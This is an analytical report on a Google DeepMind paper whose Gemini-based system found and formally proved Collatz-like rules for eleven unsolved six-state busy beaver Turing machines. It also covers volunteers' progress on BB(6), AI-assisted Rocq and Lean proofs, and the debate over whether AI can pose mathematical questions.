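In machine 3, the first two counters are the lengths of two blocks of 1s, and both are always even. Each pass shortens both blocks by 2 and adds 6 to the third counter, until one block has only two 1s left. If both blocks have two 1s left, the machine halts nine steps later. It also halts if the first has two and the second has four. The run starts (6, 2, 2), (2, 10, 2), (4, 12, 5), (2, 10, 11), (4, 22, 2). The rules also depend on whether the third counter is even, which affects the lengths of the blocks for the next series of passes.

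Machines 2, 5 and 10 have a single block that works like a supply of fuel. In machine 2, suppose that the counters are (n, 5, c), with c large. Each time the machine lowers the first counter by 1, it adds 4 to the second and takes 2 from the third. When the first counter reaches zero, the machine converts the second into a new first counter. The net effect is

(n, 5, c) → (2n + 4, 5, c − 2n − 6).

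The first counter more than doubles each time, while the third decreases and soon runs low. The machine usually refills the third counter from the second and continues. It halts only if the third counter reaches zero when the first is zero and the second is even. Working backwards from that case gives the condition c = 2a + 2 in the table.

Machine 5's instruction table differs from machine 2's in only two of the twelve entries, the ones for states C and D reading a 0. The two machines follow the same rules while there is plenty of fuel. When the fuel is almost gone, both refill the third counter to the same value but set the other two counters differently. For instance, machine 5 sets them to (n, 3) in a case where machine 2 sets them to (n + 1, 1).

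The main pipeline proved rules for machine 2 but not for machine 5, which went to the follow-up run. The two machines' rules are so similar that this difference in outcome was probably due more to luck than to difficulty. The follow-up agent, however, could read the finished proof for machine 2.

### Machine 11 and its increasingly rare tests

Machine 11 has three counters that can grow and a fourth that is always 3 or 6. Its basic rule takes 2 from a and adds 3 to b:

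C(a, b, c, d) → C(a − 2, b + 3, c, d), for a ≥ 2.

When a is down to 0 or 1, the machine moves the contents of b back into a, resets b to 3 and takes 2 from c:

C(a, b, c, d) → C(a + b + 4, 3, c − 2, d), for c ≥ 2.

Each such round makes b about 3/2 times as large, as in Antihydra. The difference is that machine 11 doesn't test anything until c runs out. When d = 3 and c reaches 0, the machine halts if a = 0 and b is odd. If it doesn't halt, it turns b into a new value of c, about half as large as b, and starts again. (If c ends at 1 instead, the machine halts when a = 0 and b is even.)

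The machine first reaches this test with a = 0 and b = 6, so it continues with c = 6. At the second test, three rounds later, a is again 0, b is 42, and c becomes 24. The machine reaches the third test after twelve more rounds, at C(1, 2277, 0, 3). This time b is odd, but a is 1, so the machine continues with c = 1,138. It reaches the fourth test 569 rounds later, when b has about 102 digits.

A computer can do that calculation in an instant. But if the machine survives the fourth test, c has about 102 digits too, and no computer could apply the rules that many times one by one. At the fifth test, the number of digits in b would itself have about a hundred digits.

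If the parities of a and b behaved like two coin flips at each test, the machine would have about a one in four chance of halting each time. A machine that keeps repeating such a test almost certainly halts eventually. So the same kind of reasoning suggests that machine 8 runs forever and that machine 11 halts, though its run could be far too long to simulate. For the same reason, volunteers expect Lucy's Moonlight to halt. Dos Santos and colleagues describe all eleven machines as Collatz-like, but they are therefore not all the same kind of problem.

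### The fifteen machines that volunteers had studied

For the other fifteen machines, people had already proposed at least some rules on the wiki or Discord. Dos Santos and colleagues credit their system with a new acceleration for only one, the two-state, five-symbol machine `1RB3LA1LA1RA1RA_2LB2RA---4RB1LB`, which mxdys had first analysed in March 2025. For the remaining fourteen, they claim to have formally proved rules similar to the known ones.

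The community considers several of these machines hard problems. By November, BusyBeaverWiki listed six of the fifteen as potential Cryptids and a seventh, a relative of Space Needle, as a Cryptid.

Dos Santos and colleagues compared their rules with the community's by running both, and sorted the machines into four classes:

| Class | Machines | How the two sets of rules compare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | Same patterns and same transitions, apart from notation |
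| Reformulated | 8 | Same behaviour, with different patterns or a different level of detail |
| Different | 3 | Genuinely different systems of rules |
| Undetermined | 2 | The researchers could not reproduce the community's rules |

One of the two exact matches is the eighth problem of the Beaver Math Olympiad. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LD_0RC1RB_0RD0RA_1LE0RD_1LF---_0LA1LA* gives an analysis by mxdys with three counters and the main rule

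(n + a, b, 2n + c) → (a, n + b, c).

The machine subtracts n from the first counter and 2n from the third, and adds n to the second. Once the first or third counter is nearly used up, other rules set up the next round. The version in BusyBeaverWiki's *Beaver Math Olympiad* needs only two numbers, which start at a = 10 and b = 12. The machine halts if a ever equals h + 1, where h is half of b, rounded down. It still hadn't halted after 8.9 trillion applications of mxdys's rules, not counting the main one.

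For a machine like this, the system contributed a proof but no new understanding of the behaviour. It found the same rules that people had found, which is a useful check on the method.

The eight reformulated systems typically have an extra counter that tracks progress through a sweep, so that one of the community's rules corresponds to several of the system's. The wiki page for one of the eight machines shows what such a difference in level looks like. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1RF_0LC0RF_1RD1LC_---0LE_0RC1LF_1RA0LE* gives detailed rules for a pattern A(x, y, z) and also faster rules for B(x, y), which is A with x = 0. With the detailed rules, part of the run is

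A(0, 8, 6) → A(4, 6, 4) → A(8, 4, 2) → A(12, 2, 0) → A(0, 16, 2).

The faster rules go from B(8, 6) to B(16, 2) in a single step. Both descriptions are correct. The faster one is better for simulation, while each rule in the detailed one covers fewer machine steps and is easier to prove.

The same class includes BMO1, the first olympiad problem, whose rules look a lot like those of machine 8. It starts from a = 1 and b = 2, and the machine halts if a and b are ever equal. If a > b, the next pair is (a − b, 4b + 2), and if a < b, it is (2a + 1, b − a). The run begins (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), and BusyBeaverWiki gives (17, 22) as the tenth pair.

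In both machines, each round subtracts one length from another and multiplies one of them, and the halting condition is an exact match. BMO1 has been public for some time as a problem for mathematicians, and nobody has solved it, which is the best available hint of how hard machine 8 might be. The wiki doesn't count even BMO1 as a Cryptid, which suggests that machine 8 would have trouble qualifying as one in the community's sense.

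Three more of the eight are versions of BMO5, which has an exponential threshold. The pair (a, b) starts at (0, 5), and the threshold is 10 × 2^a − 1. If b is below the threshold, b becomes 3b + a + 5. Otherwise, the machine subtracts the threshold from b and adds 1 to a. It halts if b is ever one less than the threshold. The run begins (0, 5), (0, 20), (1, 11), (1, 39), (2, 20), with thresholds of 9, 9, 19, 19 and 39.

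The relative of Space Needle is in this class too. Space Needle's own rule takes a number written as 2^k(2a + 1) and adds k + 3a to it. Starting from 6, this gives 10, 17, 41 and 101. The proof for its relative shows that the system can rediscover rules that involve more than testing whether a number is odd or even.

Three machines are in the "different" class, either because the community had only a partial rule or a system whose closure depended on an unproved inequality, or because the two sets of rules describe the machine at different levels. For `1RB1LA_1RC1RE_1LD0RB_1LA0LC_0RF0RD_0RB---`, volunteers had already formalised in Lean both a set of rules and a proof that the machine never halts. That proof assumed the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, which limits how close powers of different whole numbers can come to each other. According to BusyBeaverWiki, volunteers removed the assumption in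 September, a month before the paper appeared. The halting question was therefore already settled for this machine, and the Gemini-based system contributed a different description of its run.

The two undetermined machines are `1RB0LE_1LC1RA_1RA1LD_0LC0LA_0RE1RF_0RC---` and `1RB0RB_1LB0LC_1RD1LC_1RE0RA_0RF1RA_---1LB`. Their earlier rules exist only in Discord messages. The paper is inconsistent about the second machine. Its main table lists the result as similar to a comment by the user Sheep, but according to its appendix, the researchers couldn't reproduce the community's rules. The similarity is therefore unconfirmed, and the rules may be new or the same as the earlier ones.

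There is a larger inconsistency over what the proofs add. In the results section, Dos Santos and colleagues write that nobody had formally verified the earlier descriptions of the fifteen machines. But according to their table, BMO1's rules already had a Lean proof, and the community had formalised the rules of the machine with the Baker–Wüstholz assumption. The table is probably correct, since it is more specific and includes credit to others. If so, at most thirteen of the fifteen machines got their first formally proved rules from this work.

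## What volunteers and other AI systems did with the same machines

Dos Santos and colleagues gave their system the 1,094 six-state holdouts from a list dated 29 June 2026. Volunteers kept settling machines, and by the end of October their list was little more than half as long. They also used language models, but mostly to prove outright that a machine halts or never halts.

### From 3,571 holdouts to 608

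The contributor mxdys publishes the lists, and BusyBeaverWiki records their length.

| Date | Machines on the list |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 3,571 |
| 29 July 2025 | 2,728 |
| End of November 2025 | 1,416 |
| End of 2025 | 1,326 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,161 |
| 29 April 2026 | 1,104 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,094 |
| Late July 2026 | 1,064 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

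The list shrank by 63 percent in 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's review of the year, *TYBR* (2025). Progress was slow in the spring of 2026 and then sped up. The list lost 202 entries in September and 189 in October.

Some entries disappeared because volunteers merged equivalent machines, not because anyone solved them. According to BusyBeaverWiki, such mergers explain nearly all of the drop in April 2026. The contributor -d, who helped find the duplicates, estimated that another 100 to 200 remained. The June list still had some, since it included all three versions of BMO5. The wiki gives no breakdown of October's drop, so part of it may also come from mergers.

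The number of open machines also depends on which proofs people accept. At the end of March, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,161 machines for mxdys's list, 1,159 with informal proofs accepted, and 1,187 with only results verified in Rocq accepted. In early November, the count with informal proofs accepted was 998, compared with 608 on mxdys's latest list. The higher count presumably treats equivalent machines separately or was out of date.

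### Deciders and accelerated simulation

Much of the progress in late 2025 came from a new version of a decider called finite automata reduction (FAR). Like most of the deciders for BB(5), it looks for a closed set of configurations, which it describes with a finite automaton, a simple program with a fixed amount of memory that reads the tape cell by cell. In November 2025, mxdys released two lists of unsolved machines, and 118 machines on the first were not on the second. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the new FAR settled 88 of them, and individual proofs settled the other 30.

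More computing power is not always enough to make an older decider work. Iijil's decider MITMWFAR took too long to be practical on 2,650 six-state holdouts, even with settings too weak to solve the five-state machines it was meant for.

Some holdouts do halt, but only after runs too long to simulate one step at a time. The contributor prurq introduced a new simulation method in February 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Between late July and late September, volunteers reported ten six-state holdouts that halt, and prurq found five of them. None ran longer than the champion. In March, prurq and mxdys found seven other machines that enter a drifting loop after a very long lead-in.

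Using a decider called UBRRBA, mxdys listed 86 machines in August as easy to accelerate, more than the Gemini-based system's 50 six-state candidates. Accelerations are therefore not rare among the holdouts, and an ordinary program can find many of them. Dos Santos and colleagues don't say how many of their machines are on mxdys's list. If some of the eleven are, an ordinary program could already have sped them up, though its shortcuts might not amount to a short, readable set of rules with a proof that the set is closed.

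### Claude and the FRACTRAN programs

Language models were already good at this kind of proof early in 2026. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026), published in February, describes tests that Stérin and Yannick Forster ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With no help beyond the prompt, the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Rocq proof of BB(4), and 70 percent of its proofs were shorter than the originals. The originals were public, so the model may have seen them in training.

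A month later, Claude settled unsolved cases in a different model of computation, FRACTRAN. Conway based this programming language on an idea from his proof about Collatz-like rules, which was to store counters as the exponents of primes. A FRACTRAN program is a list of fractions. It starts with a whole number, multiplies it by the first fraction in the list that gives another whole number, and repeats this with the result. It halts when no fraction works. For example, the program with the single fraction 3/2 takes 8, or 2³, through 12 and 18 to 27, or 3³, and then halts.

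In November 2025, Jason Yuen, who wrote the BusyLean library, introduced BBf(n), a busy beaver function for FRACTRAN that gives the longest run of any halting program of size n. Volunteers soon found exact values up to size 20, but 397 programs of size 21 were still undecided at the end of the year. By March, 140 remained, and on 22 March Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that all of them run forever, which established that BBf(21) = 31,957,632. Claude also discovered a size-22 Cryptid, which the community named Fenrir. By 12 April, Fenrir and its relatives were the only programs of that size still undecided.

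In August, -d used a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write two deciders for size 23. These cut the holdouts from 21,233 to 694. Further work on individual programs left 13 holdouts, and 12 of these are Cryptids that behave like Hydra.

For size 24, BusyBeaverWiki lists 231,432 holdouts, or 10,838 if one accepts AI-created deciders. The distinction is sensible because an unverified decider with a bug could wrongly report that a program never halts, and the error might go unnoticed.

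### BB(5) in Lean, and machines that beep

By 14 July, Marcelo Fornet had used Claude to translate the BB(5) proof from Rocq to Lean, except for the arguments for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Volunteers added the proof for Skelet #17 on 16 July and the one for Skelet #1 on 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Two independent proof assistants have now checked the value of BB(5), though the translation gave no new mathematical result.

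Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* describes a variant of the problem in which the machine beeps whenever it is in one chosen state and does not have to halt. BBB(n) is the largest step number at which an n-state machine beeps for the last time, among machines that have a last beep. The function grows so fast that no program could compute it, even if given all the ordinary busy beaver numbers.

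For four states, the ordinary value is 107. The beeping value is 32,779,478, from a machine that Nick Drozd discovered in July 2021:

`1RB1LC_1RD1RB_0RD0RC_1LD1LA`

After that many steps, the machine is in state D with only blank tape ahead of it. Its instruction for reading a 0 in state D is `1LD`, so it moves left forever, writing 1s, and never enters another state.

Proving that no four-state machine does better is harder than proving BB(4), because for each machine that never halts, one must also show that it either keeps returning to the chosen state forever or leaves that state for good early enough. The contributor carrino began working on this with Claude in July, had fewer than 40 machines left on 31 July, and finished the proof in Rocq on 2 August.

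In late September, prurq turned to the machines with two states and five symbols. Using GPT-6 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, prurq solved 21 of the 60 holdouts in two days. The 21 probably include the family of 14 that contains one of the Gemini-based system's two candidates in this domain.

### Language models and the six-state list

On 3 July, mxdys settled a six-state holdout in Rocq with a language model's help. By 15 August the model had produced proofs for 20 machines at once. Sixteen formed a group called Counter Class 1, and the other four belonged to the Dekaheptoids group. Two of the proofs had passed review by then, and the other 18 were waiting.

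According to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys also said that the model wrote 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. All of Counter Class 1 was solved by 4 September.

These numbers add up to 62 machines, close to the 65 that left the list in August, but the two figures cover different periods. People also found several of August's results by simulation, so the figures don't show that AI did nearly all the work that month. BusyBeaverWiki calls the growing use of AI solvers a large factor in September's progress, but doesn't report how many of the 202 machines those solvers settled.

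In one of September's lists, 31 of the 40 entries removed between the 16th and the 24th were similar counters, machines that keep a number on the tape and repeatedly add to it. Once someone has a proof for one member of such a family, adapting it to the others is repetitive work that well suits a language model with access to Rocq.

People have also submitted proofs written by hand. On 4 September the contributor fifi_49513 posted an argument that one machine never halts, and mxdys confirmed it in Rocq the next day.

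### Proving the rules and proving the answer

Nearly all of these results answer the question of whether a machine halts. The system of Dos Santos and colleagues proves rules, which restate the question as arithmetic and may leave it as hard as before. Volunteers had already done this for some of the recognised Cryptids. One example, from BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LD_1RC1RA_1LD0RB_1LE1LA_1RF0RC_---1RE*, has five rules for three counters, which start at (3, 0, 0):

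- (a, b + 2, c) → (a, b, c + 3)
- (a + 1, 0, c) → (a, c, 2)
- (a + 1, 1, c) → (a, c, 6)
- (0, 1, c) → (2c + 9, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, c) → halt

The run begins (3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2), (1, 2, 2), (1, 0, 5), (0, 5, 2), (0, 3, 5), (0, 1, 8), (25, 0, 0). Each time a is 0 and b has come down to 0 or 1, the machine halts if b is 0 and continues if b is 1.

At the first test b was 1, so the machine continued with a = 25. It also continued after the second test, where c was 113,544, and the third, where c had 39,991 digits. The new value of a was then about twice c. Since a falls by only 1 at a time, no computer can reach the fourth test by applying these rules one by one.

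Both Rocq and Lean have checked the rules, but nobody knows whether the machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1LA 0LC0RC 1LE1RD 1RE1RC 1LF0LA 1LE* describes a relative of Space Needle whose rules volunteers have also proved in Lean. This machine repeatedly adds k + a to a number n = 2^k(2a + 1), and halts if n reaches a power of 2. Starting from 5, it produces 7, 10, 13, 19, 28 and 33.

Conversely, FAR can prove that a machine never halts without producing a usable description of what the machine does. The automaton only has to exclude the halting configurations, and it may be large and hard to interpret.

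Counting solved machines is therefore a poor way to judge the October paper, and counting rule systems is a poor way to judge the volunteers. But only halting proofs shorten the list of open machines that must be settled to find BB(6). Rules help if they make such a proof possible, as they did for one of the fifteen previously studied machines.

### A proof from powers of 2 and 3

The machine is `1RB1LA_1RC1RE_1LD0RB_1LA0LC_0RF0RD_0RB---`. In November 2025, mxdys found rules that describe its run with a single number n, which starts at 18. They appear in BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1LA_1RC1RE_1LD0RB_1LA0LC_0RF0RD_0RB---* and amount to a chase in stages. In stage i, there is a target

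T = 6 × 3^i + i + 4.

While the distance from n to T is even, n moves halfway towards T. Once the distance is odd, n jumps to 12 × 3^i − 1 and the next stage begins.

| Stage | Target | Values of n | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 18, 39 | 42, 21 |
| 3 | 169 | 107, 138 | 62, 31 |
| 4 | 494 | 323 | 171 |
| 5 | 1,467 | 971, 1219, 1343, 1405, 1436 | 496, 248, 124, 62, 31 |

The rule for the jump applies only if the last distance in stage i is at least 2i + 14. In stage 5 the minimum is 24 and the distance is 31, so the rule applies. If the last distance in any stage were too small, the rules would no longer describe what the machine does, and the machine might halt.

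From stage 3 onwards, each stage begins at a distance of 2 × 3^i + i + 5. The machine therefore runs forever if halving this number until it is odd always leaves at least 2i + 14.

This could fail in a late stage only if 2 × 3^i + i + 5 were a fairly small odd number times an enormous power of 2. Then 2 × 3^i would differ from that product by only i + 5, which is tiny in comparison. The Baker–Wüstholz theorem limits how close the two can be.

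The contributor Pomme used a result from an outside paper to prove informally that the condition always holds. Pomme, Autumn Pan and another volunteer also wrote programs that checked it over a finite range. People found this convincing, but formalising the theorem itself would have been a major project. On 12 April 2026, volunteers instead used Claude Opus and Aristotle to help formalise the statement that the machine never halts if the Baker–Wüstholz bound is true.

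In September they completed a formal proof that avoids the theorem and needs no new axioms. Getting from mxdys's rules to that proof took about ten months.

This is an encouraging precedent for the eleven new machines, since exact rules turned a question about a tape into a solvable problem in number theory. But the case was favourable because the stages have a simple formula, so one inequality covers the whole infinite run. Nobody has found a comparable formula for machine 8, where each pair of counters depends on the previous pair in an apparently chaotic way.

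### What became of the paper's machines

The other previously studied machines have run longer without halting. Andrew Ducharme had applied BMO5's rules more than 33 trillion times by September 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LD_1LC0RA_1RA1LB_1LA1LE_1RF0LC_---0RE*. By then, both numbers in the pair had about two million digits, and the machine still hadn't halted.

Volunteers also tried to find out how hard problems like BMO1, which has two numbers and two cases, are in general. A contributor called star proved that rules of this kind with two numbers can carry out any computation, given as many cases as needed. Ligocki sketched a proof that two cases are also enough, given as many numbers as needed. The community then learned that Amir Ben-Amram had already proved both results in 2015.

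No algorithm can therefore predict every rule in either family. BMO1 satisfies both restrictions, and star thinks it likely, but has not proved, that no algorithm can predict every rule that does. Like Conway's theorem, these results do not show that BMO1 itself cannot be solved.

The system had also selected 26 candidates for which it proved nothing. Dos Santos and colleagues note that some of their 52 candidates have since been resolved, but don't say which. By early November, BusyBeaverWiki listed one of the 26 unproved candidates, `1RB0RE_1LC0RA_1LA1LD_1LC1LF_0LC0LB_1LE---`, as a Cryptid that probably halts.

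Nobody seems to have publicly reported a solution to any of the eleven new machines by early December, though one could exist in a Discord thread. In early November, the wiki's lists of Cryptids and potential Cryptids included none of the eleven, and its page on BB(6) didn't mention the paper. That was only about two weeks after publication, too soon to tell what the community will decide.

On 22 October the Russian technology site iXBT covered the work in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* ["Google DeepMind's AI independently derived and proved mathematical regularities for 11 machines"] (2026). The article says that it is still unknown whether the machines halt, and that the label "Cryptid" depends on whether the community accepts it.

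Machine 11 probably has the best chance of being accepted as a Cryptid, because its increasingly rare tests resemble those of the Cryptid above with the 39,991-digit counter.

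## What the authors claim about autonomous discovery, and how far it holds

Dos Santos and colleagues present the eleven machines as evidence for a larger claim about AI in mathematics. They argue that the best-known successes answer questions people had already posed, such as an AI system's medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Their own system takes machines whose behaviour nobody had explained, finds the structure in it, and arrives at a precise question by itself.

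Machine 8 best supports the claim. In June it was a 41-character code on a list of about a thousand, and it is now a problem about two numbers that anyone who can do simple arithmetic can understand. Since no program can compute BB(n) for every n, there will always be machines that existing methods can't settle, however capable AI becomes. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the busy beaver problem could supply an autonomous system with questions indefinitely.

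### Gowers and Tao on what mathematics is for

The contrast between answering and asking comes partly from Timothy Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build and understand theories. The first group values a theory because it helps solve problems, and the second values a problem because it leads to better theories. Most mathematicians do some of both.

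Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that problem-solving used to be a good stand-in for the other goals of mathematics. A person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique that students learned and others applied elsewhere. AI can produce the solution without the rest, so the number of solved problems stops being a useful measure. Tao therefore adds that someone should also verify the solution and explain it clearly, other mathematicians should absorb it, and it should eventually enter the field's standard theory. He considers building theories at least as important as solving problems, but leaves it for a separate analysis.

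The essays by Gowers and Tao support the premise that a count of solved problems is a poor measure of what AI contributes to mathematics, but neither quite makes the authors' broader argument. Gowers wrote largely to defend problem-solvers, whose subjects he thought other mathematicians undervalued. Tao's chain begins with an open problem, and he worries mainly about what happens after the proof, because he expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them. A system that adds more open problems doesn't help with that.

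### What people supplied and what the system supplied

The word "autonomous" is fair for some parts of the work and misleading for others.

| Part of the work | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of machines | The busy beaver problem, the list of holdouts, the test for becoming a candidate | In the follow-up run, which remaining candidates to try |
| Form of the answer | Tapes as repeated blocks, recurring patterns, a closed set of rules | The rules themselves |
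| Experiments | The simulator and its limits | Which made-up tapes to run |
| Proofs | The definition of a Turing machine, a Lean library, the permitted axioms | Informal proofs, corrected rules, Lean proofs |
| Follow-up run | The prompt, the points system, the auditor's instructions | Rules and proofs for 18 machines |
| Assessment | Reading the Lean statements, comparing them with earlier work, provisionally calling the machines Cryptids | None |

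In the main pipeline, no person helped with an individual machine between the start of its simulation and the end of its Lean proof. The system therefore did a substantial amount of work independently, including the step that would normally take a volunteer an evening of studying a printout of the tape.

But people had already made the most important decision, to look for arithmetic in the lengths of repeated blocks. Busy beaver researchers took decades to learn how well this works. Once someone has turned the tape into triples like (2, 1, 8) and (4, 1, 14), the remaining task is hard but much narrower. The volunteers' deciders had also removed nearly all the machines with simple behaviour, so the system searched where unusual rules were most likely.

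Dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their approach is "not entirely open-ended" because it accelerates machines with Collatz-like behaviour, which mathematicians already study. A machine that keeps returning to one sequence of blocks, with only the lengths changing, is likely to have roughly Collatz-like rules, even though the filter doesn't require them. The choice of representation therefore largely determines in advance what kind of rule the system will find.

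### Compared with AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaEvolve and the AI co-mathematician

Three other Google DeepMind systems help to show what is different here.

| System | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | A mathematical statement in Lean | A checked proof or disproof |
| AlphaEvolve | A program and a way to score it | A program with a better score |
| AI co-mathematician | A research topic and continuing guidance from a mathematician | Ideas, literature searches, calculations and proofs |
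| The main pipeline | A machine's code | A set of rules and a checked proof that they describe the machine |

AlphaProof Nexus is the clearest contrast, because each Lean statement existed before the agent started and the agent could change only the parts that people had marked. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences.

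Someone has to restate some open questions before a system that can only prove or disprove statements can attempt them. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, splits the problem into three claims, one for each number. The busy beaver system doesn't need anyone to do this, because it works out the statement of its theorem as it finds the rules.

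The division between posing problems and solving them is less sharp than the table suggests. In one optimisation problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues left the step sizes of an algorithm blank. AlphaProof Nexus chose them and proved how fast the resulting algorithm converges, so it helped determine the theorem. In graph theory, experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the researchers formulate two new variants of an old conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one of them.

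Computers have also posed mathematical questions before. In 1996, a program called Graffiti posed another graph theory conjecture that AlphaProof Nexus later proved. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of corrected versions of two conjectures from *Written on the Wall II*, a list generated by one of Graffiti's successors. Tsoukalas and colleagues call linking automatic conjectures to automatic proofs a future opportunity. Dos Santos and colleagues have made that link in one narrow area, which seems a better description of their advance than the claim that AI has begun to ask questions.

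They object that AlphaEvolve needs a score it can improve gradually, which most of mathematics doesn't provide because a proof normally either works or fails. Tsoukalas and colleagues had the same problem when they added an evolutionary search to AlphaProof Nexus, and got around it by having a cheaper Gemini model rank unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The busy beaver system also depends on scores. The main pipeline measures the share of transitions that a conjecture predicts, and the follow-up agent earned more points for more compressed rules. Both scores are easy to calculate because a Turing machine can be run exactly, an advantage few other areas of mathematics offer.

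### Whether a new rule system is a new question

The question "does this machine halt?" was already on the volunteers' list. The system replaced it with an equivalent question about numbers. The new version is useful because it removes thousands of irrelevant steps and lets people use number theory, but it still reformulates a question that people had selected.

Each of the eleven results gives a new problem, though the types of problem are much more familiar. As far as anyone knows, an answer for machine 8 wouldn't settle machine 9, and an answer for Antihydra wouldn't settle either of them. But machine 8, for example, halts on an exact match, as BMO1 does.

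Theory-building in Gowers's sense would go further. It might explain why so many six-state machines halt only on such a match, or find a property that settles several of them at once. Machines 2 and 5 would be a natural place to start because their rules are nearly identical. The paper prints the two systems separately and doesn't comment on the resemblance. It also doesn't discuss which of the eleven machines probably halt, although the rules allow a rough estimate for machines 8 and 11.

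The result would be stronger if the system identified these similarities itself or proposed a conjecture about a whole family of machines. Dos Santos and colleagues set an even more ambitious goal of building a system that discovers new classes of open problems and finds the corresponding Turing machines.

### Whether the supply is really endless

Dos Santos and colleagues call the domain open-ended, citing *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That paper defines a system as open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to some observer. They are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, later products become harder to predict. A list of the even numbers is not novel, because it holds no surprises after the first few terms. The products are learnable if seeing more of the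 earlier ones helps the observer predict later ones, which it would not do for a stream of random digits.

Uncomputability guarantees that there will always be machines the system can't settle, but it doesn't guarantee that those machines have short rules. Some may be hard because their tapes never take a regular form, and the system would return nothing for them. In this experiment, most of the holdouts never became candidates.

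The list of machines in this experiment will also run out. There are about 5,000 times as many seven-state tables as six-state ones, so more machines are easy to find, but the problems they yield could be variations on the same few types. An observer who knew Antihydra, BMO1 and Lucy's Moonlight could have guessed the general form of many of the eleven rule systems. By the standard of Hughes and colleagues, the rule systems seem quite learnable but only slightly novel.

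The main pipeline also treats each machine separately, so it is no better at the thousandth machine than at the first. The follow-up agent comes closer to open-ended work because it could read the earlier proofs and build on them. Dos Santos and colleagues don't give the order in which it solved the machines, so it is unclear whether later ones became easier for it.

Other parts of mathematics also have an endless supply of questions like these. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The busy beaver problem's advantages are more practical, since it sorts the questions by size, simulation provides exact data, and a community already tracks which machines are unsolved.

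### Whether the questions are worth asking

Dos Santos and colleagues concede that the questions may have no wider importance for mathematics. Progress on a Cryptid could in theory help mathematicians understand the Collatz conjecture, but they call this speculative.

The best reply is that proving the value of BB(6) requires settling all eleven machines, whether or not these questions matter by themselves. For a machine with chaotic arithmetic, exact rules are probably the first step of any proof, as they were for the machine that volunteers settled with powers of 2 and 3. Deciders can sometimes do without rules, but they had already failed on these eleven.

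The value of a reduction also depends on what the problem reduces to. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, points out that mathematicians would often accept a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, as a definitive result. Such a proof shows that the conjecture is at least as hard as a problem many people have failed to solve. The eleven reductions don't show this, because they lead to Collatz-like questions that nobody had studied before, and some of those could be easy.

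About six weeks before the paper appeared, 25 Fields medallists published a statement that called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI had just announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, using thousands of agents. The medallists argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, which takes time and contact between people. More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week.

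The most direct part of this criticism doesn't apply to the busy beaver work, since nobody was racing to explain machine 8. The work also does fairly well on one of Tao's tests. Tao thinks mathematicians should regard a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Most of the eleven rule systems fit on part of a page, and each rule follows from tracking the head across a few blocks, so a person could explain them. But the paper offers little explanation. It includes none of the informal proofs that the main pipeline wrote, and the appendix gives the rules with hardly any commentary.

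However, the medallists also worry about the loss of training, in asking questions as much as in answering them. In the text published by Digi24 in *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they write that training should develop people's understanding and their ability to form new questions. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with a story that shows how training can do this. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote out the differences between successive cubes. He then took the differences of those differences, and eventually noticed that repeating this with nth powers always gives the constant n! in the end. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot from the attempt.

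Gemini, too, found a rule in a table of numbers for each machine. Volunteers have learned their craft from this kind of exercise, and they may have fewer chances to practice if a program finds the rules first. But several hundred holdouts remain, with many more at seven states, so volunteers are unlikely to run out of chances soon.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a more relaxed view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Many mathematicians may be needed to interpret what an AI system produces, as is already true of some human proofs. Mathematicians have barely begun that work for the eleven machines.

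### What the paper does not measure

Tao complains that reports of AI successes often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power. Dos Santos and colleagues disclose some of this. They state how many machines they tried, name all 52 candidates, give the main settings and print the follow-up prompt. Readers can see the failures as well as the successes, which is unusual for such announcements.

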